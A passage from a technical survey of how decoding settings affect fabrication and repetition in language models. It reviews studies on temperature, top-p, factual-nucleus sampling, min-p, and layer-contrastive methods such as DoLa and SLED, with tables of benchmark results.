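| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

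GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next performed equally well on the shortest documents, but at 200,000 tokens GLM 4.6 invented answers to more than two-thirds of the trap questions. A company would therefore reduce fabrication far more by testing several models on documents of realistic length, and by supplying fewer documents at a time, than by tuning the temperature.

### Smaller studies from 2026

The effect of temperature on fabrication may depend on what the prompt tells the model to do. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements. They wrote the advertisements to tempt the model into adding skills the candidates did not have. A program then counted four kinds of error, such as listing a technology that did not exist when the candidate held the job. The model worked without safeguards in one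 condition, while in the other the prompt forbade invention and further checks rejected faulty drafts.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé without safeguards | Errors per résumé with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

As the temperature rose, errors became rarer when the prompt had no safeguards but more common when it did. This is what we would expect from the earlier example of the missing birthplace. If the prompt forbids invention, an accurate rewrite is probably the most likely text, and a low temperature makes the model more likely to produce it. Without that instruction, the most likely text may contain the invented skill.

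Both trends are uncertain, however. The résumés differed so much that the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 1.0 to 4.0 errors. With safeguards, errors rose only from three to six across all 25 résumés. One of the safeguards also removed mentions of unfamiliar cloud services using the same code as the error counter, so the counter could not detect any that the safeguard missed. Indukuri and Agrawal urge caution about the downward trend.

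The instructions had a much clearer effect. At a temperature of 0, adding them to the prompt with no other safeguard cut detected errors from 62 to none.

*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) found that temperature had almost no effect for most models. The researchers gave medical questions and relevant text to four models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They broke each answer into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and scored how closely these matched the statements in a reference answer. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

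| Model, on consumer health questions | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Falcon-7B is the exception, as its score also fell on questions about biomedical research, from 0.45 to 0.39, while the other three models' scores changed by about 0.01. This may be because Falcon was not instruction-tuned. Arumugam and colleagues describe the other three models as instruction-tuned but include Falcon only as a baseline. Such further training tends to concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. Without it, unlikely tokens would have more probability, and a high temperature would raise it further.

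These scores reflect similarity to a reference answer, so they are a poor measure of fabrication. An answer can lose points for leaving something out or adding a correct detail. The scores also do not show whether a model would indicate that the text lacks an answer.

*Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study from Old Dominion University, separated variety from error more directly. It used nine questions about a machine-learning textbook, each with a fixed passage from the book. A model answered every question 30 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 1,350 responses. The answers differed more in meaning as the temperature rose, especially for hard questions, but a second model rated them an average of 0.996 out of 1 for correctness and 0.998 for agreement with the passage.

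The answers could therefore vary considerably without becoming wrong. But the 1,350 responses covered only nine questions, and the scores were so close to the maximum that temperature had little room to affect them. A harder test with unanswerable questions might give a different result.

### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

In Roig's data, temperature had its strongest effect on how often replies never ended. The study counted a reply as a loop if it reached the maximum length before finishing, which could include a few replies that were merely long. Loops were rare when the documents totaled 32,000 tokens but became more common when they were longer. The table gives the share of replies that looped in five of the ten worst-affected cases.

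| Model and document length | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

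In eight of the ten cases, the looping rate fell at every temperature step from 0 to 1. This consistency makes the result far more convincing than the near-even split on fabrication. GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at 0 as at 1, but the ratio is that large because its rate at 1 was tiny. The absolute difference was about 2.5 points, compared with 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Loops form because repetition makes further repetition more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by repeating a sentence in a model's input and recording each token's probability at every repetition. After one occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that had a high probability at the start, which greedy decoding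 tends to produce.

Greedy decoding cannot leave a repetition loop once the loop's next token is the most probable one at every step. Sampling can leave it by drawing a different token. Suppose a model has begun to repeat a ten-token sentence, and gives each token a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative the remaining 0.05. The chance of leaving the loop during one repetition is zero at a temperature of 0, about 0.6% at 0.4, 14% at 0.7 and 40% at 1. If further repetitions raise the probability of each token to 0.999, the chance drops to 1% even at a temperature of 1, so a model that does not leave the loop early may never leave it.

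Long documents may make this worse. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that during a loop, some attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on earlier text, attended mostly to the most recent repeated passage. Some software for running models saves memory by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention, so it can discard the varied text that might have helped the model recover. Smaller models fell into loops sooner and more often.

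Language models probably get stuck in loops for more than one reason. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared repetition that arose by itself with repetition prompted by showing a model the same phrase twice. The model produced identical text in both cases but relied on partly different attention heads.

A model can also start looping when it is uncertain how to proceed. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Another small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems but 13% of the easiest.

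To explain this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle. At each step, the training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. At a junction with five paths, a model that cannot distinguish the right one splits the 70% evenly, giving each path a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start has a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. In the previous section, "I don't know" was more probable than any of 365 equally unlikely birthdays for the same reason, but here the most probable option is a pointless return to earlier text.

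A higher temperature breaks such loops, but it doesn't teach the model the right path. In a version of the puzzle whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the model took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

For document questions, Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise between accuracy and avoiding loops. However, a temperature of 0.4 often fails to prevent most of the loops. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, still looped in more than 10% of its replies at that setting. Another possible remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Roig proposes testing it at a temperature of 0 but has not done so. The penalty could also cause errors, because a correct answer about a lease often has to repeat the same names and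 amounts.

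## Nucleus sampling and its factual variant in long text

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, now called top-p, to make long machine-written text read more like human writing. They did not measure whether the text was true. Later experiments on early models found that the extra variety came with more factual errors. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) therefore designed a variant that allows less randomness towards the end of each sentence. In chat models, the choice between these methods has made less difference, and the better one has varied with the subject.

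### Repetition and the unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the words in a text.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
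|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k of 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text far more predictable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they often don't choose the most likely word.

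Unrestricted sampling avoided repetition but often produced nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability is higher than it should be. Top-p removes most of the tail but keeps several good candidates, which is why the perplexity of its text came so close to that of human text.

Readable text can still be wrong. When GPT-2 continued a news story about stranded whales, unrestricted sampling produced a made-up word, "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird. Top-p sampling produced real words, but the text confused the whales with birds.

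In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later explained part of top-p's success. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could appear at that point in human text. This does not guarantee factual accuracy, because human text can also give a wrong birth year after "was born in".

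### How small risks add up

Lee and colleagues point out that "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if a single token changes to 1962. Suppose a model gives 1961 a probability of 0.85 and 1962 a probability of 0.07, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. A top-p of 0.9 removes those other tokens but keeps 1962, and rescaling raises its probability to 0.076. A top-p of 0.8 leaves only 1961.

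Such risks matter more in long answers. If a biography states 50 facts, and random sampling has a 2% chance of making each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. Halving the risk per fact to 1% lowers this to 39%. A one-fact answer would be wrong only 2% of the time at the original rate, so a test with short answers can make the risk look negligible.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one wrong word can lead to another. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT two versions of an unfinished sentence about subtraction in Roman numerals. ChatGPT correctly completed the version ending in "a smaller value" by saying that this goes before a larger one. It completed the version ending in "a larger value" by saying that this goes before a smaller one, which is false, though it could have made the sentence true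 by writing "after".

### Early evidence that variety costs accuracy

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) compared decoding methods in a chatbot based on BART, a 400-million-parameter model. The test conversations came from pairs of people, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. The researchers scored each chatbot reply from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the Wikipedia passage that the person had used at that point, a measure they call Knowledge F1.

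| Decoding | Score from memory | Score with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| Top-p of 0.3 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| Top-k of 10 | 14.4 | 19.0 |

With retrieved documents, beam search and a top-p of 0.3 matched the wording of the human replies about equally well (23.1 and 23.0). Together with top-p's lower Knowledge F1, this suggests that the top-p replies were just as fluent but less well informed.

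Knowledge F1 measures false statements only indirectly, since a reply can lose points by mentioning a different true fact. Across several chatbot designs, its correlation with the hallucination rate found by human judges was −0.95, but the judges did not compare decoding methods. Retrieval affected the score more than decoding did. With retrieved documents, even nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.9 scored higher than beam search without them.

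Lee and colleagues measured factual errors more directly. They had models continue 16,000 short claims from an existing fact-checking dataset, half of them true and half false. One true claim was "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath." The models came from Nvidia, had between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, and had not been further trained to act as chatbots.

The main measure was the share of names, dates and other named entities in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table gives this error rate for the true prompts.

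| Model size (parameters) | Errors, greedy | Errors, top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% |

Top-p raised the error rate by 12 to 15 percentage points over greedy decoding at every model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model made fewer errors with greedy decoding than a model 64 times as large did with top-p. Top-p also lowered the share of continuations that followed logically from Wikipedia sentences. For the largest model, that share was 31.9% with greedy decoding and 11.8% with top-p.

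Both measures correlated well with one researcher's judgments of 200 continuations (−0.77 for the error rate and 0.81 for the second measure). The correlations weakened to −0.46 and 0.47 against a majority vote that included two paid annotators.

Greedy decoding also had an unfair advantage, because a text that repeats one safe statement has few chances to be wrong. After the prompt "San Francisco is the location of a bridge", greedy decoding repeatedly produced the statement that the bridge is located in San Francisco, which is accurate but adds nothing to the prompt. Top-p produced the false statement that San Francisco is an island.

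### A threshold that tightens within each sentence

Factual-nucleus sampling tries to keep most of the accuracy of greedy decoding without the repetition. Lee and colleagues reasoned that almost any word can start a true sentence, but few can finish one. Their rule therefore lowers the top-p threshold as a sentence goes on:

$$p_t = \max(\omega,\ p \times \lambda^{t-1})$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ is the decay factor and $\omega$ is a floor. At each step, the software multiplies the previous threshold by $\lambda$, but never lets it fall below $\omega$. After a full stop, the threshold returns to $p$. With a starting threshold of 0.9, a decay factor of 0.9 and a floor of 0.3, it falls as follows:

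| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

If each word in the Obama sentence is one token, the year comes sixth, where the threshold is 0.53. The rule excludes 1962, which an ordinary top-p of 0.9 would allow. Once the threshold falls to 0.3, the rule matches greedy decoding whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.3.

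Lee and colleagues tested each part of the rule on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct four-token sequences in ten continuations of the same prompt, relative to their length.

| Decoding | Errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Decay only | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
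| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

With a floor of 0.3, the factual-nucleus rule removed about four-fifths of the extra errors that top-p had caused, and the text was far less repetitive than with greedy decoding. A lower fixed top-p also reduced errors, but the factual-nucleus rule produced fewer at any given level of diversity, so the position of the randomness mattered as well as the amount.

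The assumption about position fails when a sentence begins with the fact. The threshold is strict for the author's name in "The novel is by Nicholas Sparks" but at its loosest in "Nicholas Sparks wrote the novel". It is also at its loosest for a one-word answer. Because the rule resets the threshold at every full stop, the one in "Dr." could loosen it just before a surname. In a long list without full stops, the threshold would stay at the floor even where variety does no harm.

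The rule also cannot correct a false answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Lee and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", but greedy decoding produced that sentence, so a stricter threshold would have made it more likely.

The study's largest improvement came mostly from training. Combining factual-nucleus sampling with further training on Wikipedia reduced the 530-billion-parameter model's error rate from 33.3% to 14.5%. The training put the article's title before every sentence and concentrated on predicting the second half of each sentence. With ordinary top-p sampling, this training alone reduced the error rate to 18.3%, about 80% of the total improvement.

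### Mixed results in chat models

Li and colleagues tested decoding on models trained as chatbots. They used 1,000 questions from five subject areas, chosen from a set on which ChatGPT's answers tended to vary. GPT-4 split each response into factual statements and judged whether they were true. It agreed with human annotators more than 91% of the time in every subject. The table shows the average share of false statements in Llama 2-Chat 7B's responses.

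| Decoding | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | General knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 26.7% | 24.6% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| Top-p of 0.5 | 34.5% | 21.3% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 25.4% |
| Top-k of 20 | 34.0% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 27.2% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Beam search | 32.5% | 21.1% | 14.6% | 25.2% | 29.2% | 24.5% |
| Factual-nucleus | 29.1% | 24.5% | 11.3% | 26.6% | 32.2% | 24.7% |

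The average hallucination rates for top-p sampling and greedy decoding differ by only about 1 percentage point. The results partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that sampling causes more hallucination in professional fields and greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones, but there are exceptions. Top-p did better in finance, a professional field. In science, the paper gives top-p's rate as 15.1% in one table and 13.1% in another, so it is unclear whether top-p was worse than greedy decoding. ChatGPT's rates differed by less than 2 points between the two methods in every subject, and greedy decoding did slightly better on general knowledge, contrary to the claimed pattern.

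With about 200 questions per subject, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, though the 8-point gap in biomedicine is less likely to be. But giving Llama 2-Chat web search results reduced its average rate from 25.2% to 19.1%, a much larger improvement than any decoding rule achieved.

The effect was probably smaller than in Lee and colleagues' experiment because chatbot training concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and because a top-p of 0.5 leaves far fewer alternatives than 0.9.

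### The dispute over min-p

Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Andrew Baker first shared the idea with hobbyists. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for a talk in 2025.

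The earlier example of 10,000 irrelevant tokens shows why min-p might help. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.03, and a top-p of 0.9 keeps about 9,000 of the irrelevant tokens. Each irrelevant token is only about 0.3% as likely as the right one, so a min-p of 0.05 removes them all. Min-p has this advantage only if the software applies temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, a top-p of 0.9 also leaves only the right token.

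Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. The original human study had left out a third of its scores, those for sampling without truncation, and had pooled all its conditions into one statistical test. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons, min-p scored significantly higher in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In a second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p led in some conditions, but only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others.

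Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the methods on school mathematics problems, using models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They compared each method's best score after trying equal numbers of settings, because the best of many noisy results tends to be higher than the best of a few. Min-p did about as well as the other methods. With a different prompt format, it outperformed them for two of 12 models. In the original paper's comparisons judged by a language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling.

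Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where every method does worse than at ordinary ones. The dispute has little bearing on factual recall, since mathematics problems mainly test reasoning. The original paper also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge, but Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat that test.

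At a temperature of 1, top-p and min-p fall between greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling in randomness. Large models are about equally accurate at temperatures of 0 and 1, so these rules may have little effect on accuracy in current models.

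## DoLa: comparing early and late layers of a model

Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p leave the candidate tokens in the same order. Contrastive decoding can move a true answer ahead of a false one, because it scores each token by how much higher its probability is in one set of predictions than in a second, weaker set. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, takes both sets from the same model, one from a late layer and the other from an earlier layer. In 2023 it produced large gains on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Later studies of newer models have found little or no gain on ordinary factual questions.

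### Subtracting a weaker model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large model with a small one from the same family, such as the versions of Meta's OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Small models are more prone to repeat themselves and drift off topic, so the method marks down tokens that the small model also likes:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{large}}(x) - \log p_{\text{small}}(x)$$

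On its own, this subtraction can give nonsense tokens high scores. In one example, the correct next token was the year 1961, but "NetMessage" scored highest. The large model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion, but that was about 37,500 times the small model's probability. The subtraction can also give obvious choices low scores. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was almost zero and worse continuations scored higher.

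Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint that keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the most likely token's probability in the large model, the same rule as a min-p of 0.1. This removes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

The constraint alone can make a method appear more accurate when it is compared with unrestricted sampling. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the benefits reported for contrastive methods in image-reading models came from a shift towards greedy decoding. It also found that greedy decoding did better than any of the contrastive methods.

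The two-model method was originally meant to produce fluent, coherent text. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested its effect on truthfulness using Meta's LLaMA models. With the 7-billion-parameter model as the weaker partner, the 33-billion-parameter model answered "I have no comment" to 63% of the TruthfulQA questions, up from 38%. The prompt suggested that reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following the prompt. The subtraction amplifies any behavior that is stronger in the larger model, whether or not it reflects factual knowledge.

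*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Giving the small model's term more weight raised the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93% but lowered the share of informative ones from 76% to 42%.

### Using an earlier layer as the weaker model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 7B. Normally only the last layer's output goes on to become logits. DoLa converts the output of some earlier layers in the same way, then chooses each token in four steps:

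1. Calculate next-token probabilities from the last layer and from a set of earlier layers.
2. Pick the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability in the last layer.
4. For each remaining token, subtract the early layer's log-probability from the last layer's, and apply the softmax to the results.

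The measure of difference in the second step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\log 2$, about 0.69, when they have no token in common.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, though Seattle is better known. Suppose these are the only two candidates and the layers give them the following probabilities.

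| | Seattle | Olympia | Divergence from last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.082 |
| Layer 24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Last layer | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| DoLa's result | 0.12 | 0.88 | |

Greedy decoding outputs "Seattle". DoLa selects layer 16 to compare with the final layer. Subtracting log probabilities is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so each city's final-layer probability is divided by its layer-16 probability. This gives $0.55/0.90 = 0.61$ for Seattle and $0.45/0.10 = 4.5$ for Olympia. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.12 for Seattle and 0.88 for Olympia.

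The same arithmetic can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the question is instead about the state's largest city, which is Seattle. The last layer gives Seattle 0.85 and Olympia 0.15, and the early layer gives them 0.95 and 0.05. DoLa then gives Olympia 0.77 and Seattle 0.23. The plausibility constraint prevents this only if the right answer is more than ten times as likely as every other candidate.

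DoLa relies on the hypothesis that factual knowledge emerges in a model's later layers, while plausible-sounding alternatives are already present in earlier ones. Chuang and colleagues tested this by finding the layer whose predictions differed most from the last layer's as LLaMA 7B processed news text. For the names of people, places and organisations, this was layer 20 or later in 59% of cases. For other words, the figure was 22%, and the layer was usually the first. The model's predictions were therefore often still changing in the later layers when the next word was a name.

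Part of that revision may be a change of format. The step that produces logits is suited to the last layer's output, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it often produces gibberish when applied to early layers. Belrose and colleagues introduced a learned translation for each layer in 2023, which shows that facts often appear much earlier than applying that step directly suggests. In a 12-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that this translation raised the first layer's accuracy at predicting the next token from 3% to 9%. The last layer reached 39%, so the later layers still added a great deal, though the test covered all tokens, not only facts.

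### The results of 2023

Chuang and colleagues used four LLaMA models that had no chat training. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person (no wait is needed). A version of GPT-3 trained to grade answers judged whether each free-form answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

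| Model, greedy → DoLa | Truthful and informative | Truthful | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 12 to 17 percentage points comes from the first column. For the two smaller models, most of that gain reflects fewer false answers. The 33-billion-parameter model, however, gave more false answers with DoLa (43.6%) than without it (37.5%), because it stopped abstaining on many questions. Excluding abstentions, though, the share of its answers that were truthful rose from 39% to 53%.

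DoLa improved some answers and made others worse. With greedy decoding, the model dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776, but with DoLa it correctly answered 2 August. The model abstained under greedy decoding when asked about the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide.

Gains on other tests were smaller. On FACTOR, where the model has to pick the one accurate continuation of a passage from four options, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points. It rose by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.8. DoLa increased the time to generate each token by 1% to 8%.

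### Why TruthfulQA flatters the method

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the software scores ready-made answers instead of having the model write its own. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores highest, and MC2 is the share of total probability that goes to the true answers. DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points. It raised MC1 by 6.6 points for the smallest LLaMA model, but by less than 1 point or not at all for the others.

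Much of the MC2 gain comes from leaving out the final softmax and has little to do with knowledge emerging between layers. Chuang and colleagues left it out on this test because the scores were better without it. For LLaMA 7B, MC2 rose from 40.6% to 52.2% with the softmax and to 63.8% without it, so omitting it accounts for half of the gain.

Comparing the last layer with layer 0 still produced about 90% of the MC2 gain in all four models. Layer 0 represents only the latest token, before the model has processed any context, so it can hardly contain a popular misconception about the question. The contrast between a tempting answer and a true one therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

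The plausibility constraint may explain some of it. Chuang and colleagues gave each token that failed the constraint a score of −1,000, and ready-made answers often contain words that the model would not have chosen. A single unexpected word can decide which answer scores highest, regardless of which earlier layer is subtracted. Running the test with the constraint but no subtraction would separate the two effects.

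Chuang and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2 with DoLa, which may also have affected the free-form answers. Common software applies such a penalty to tokens in the prompt as well, and the TruthfulQA prompt contains the words "I have no comment", so the penalty alone could have discouraged abstention. They report the penalty's separate effect only on StrategyQA and the mathematics problems, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding.

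### Newer models

The multiple-choice gains do replicate. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) tested DoLa on ten models, none of them labelled as a chat version. MC1 rose in all ten, by 1.6 to 9.3 points. FACTOR scores improved in 16 of 20 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 63.9% to 67.4% on Wikipedia passages. But Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, fell from 67.7% to 46.5% on news passages.

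The evidence is mixed for chat-trained models. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DoLa with greedy decoding on five models that wrote their own answers. All except the Llama model were chat versions. The table gives the change in percentage points. LongFact asks for long answers, and its score is the share of individual claims that GPT-4o-mini judged true.

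| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | LongFact | StrategyQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | −5.0 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.8 | +0.4 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +7.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | −4.2 |

Chat training does not always remove the TruthfulQA gain, since Mistral and Gemma improved by more than 7 points. But the gain did not carry over to long answers, where every model's LongFact score changed by less than 1 point. With only 120 prompts, differences that small could easily be noise.

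*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary recall because it tested DoLa on two large sets of trivia and search-engine questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With DoLa, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.0% to 67.3% exactly correct answers on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.3% on Natural Questions. The scores of two smaller Llama models and a Mistral model changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, DoLa reduced the same Llama 3.1 model's truthful answers from 89% to 79% but increased its informative answers from 42% to 66%, much as it had for LLaMA 33B in 2023.

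Yu and colleagues also found a likely reason DoLa had no effect on recall. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the entropy of the early layer's probabilities averaged 11.75, close to the maximum of 11.76 for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the early layer was giving almost every token the same probability. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged, so greedy decoding picks the same token as it would without DoLa.

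On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, DoLa always selected the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the choice was limited to the upper half of the model's layers and layer 0 when it was limited to the lower half.

Sun found no benefit from DoLa on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Seven versions of DoLa gave answers that were both truthful and informative 58% to 60% of the time, compared with about 61% for greedy decoding. Sun had to reimplement DoLa because the original code did not work with Llama 3. The samples were too small to establish a loss of 1 or 2 points, but probably large enough to detect a gain of 12 points.

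Telling the same model to reason before answering helped much more, raising its TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 73.0% and its TriviaQA score from 75.6% to 81.2%. Sun suggests that chat training already provides much of the benefit that changing the probabilities could bring.

### Successors

Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) uses every layer. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), it contrasts the last layer with earlier ones to estimate knowledge that is stored in the model but underrepresented in its output, then moves the final logits partway toward this estimate. In the Google Research post *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that SLED improves accuracy by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa, and takes about 4% longer than DoLa.

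One of their examples fits poorly with DoLa's hypothesis. A shop gives a 10% discount on six toys at 10 tokens each, and the model writes "6 x 10 =", omitting the discount. Many intermediate layers had correctly predicted another "x" where the last layer predicted "=", so subtracting one of those layers' predictions from the last layer's would have made the mistake more likely.

Zhang and colleagues found that SLED changed the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by between −2.2 and +0.7 points across their five models. Their own method trains a small network to decide at which tokens to apply the contrast. It raised that share by 5 to 13 points, but raised the LongFact score by only 0.2 to 2.2 points.

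*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses linear regression to track how each token's logit changes from layer to layer, and reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA.

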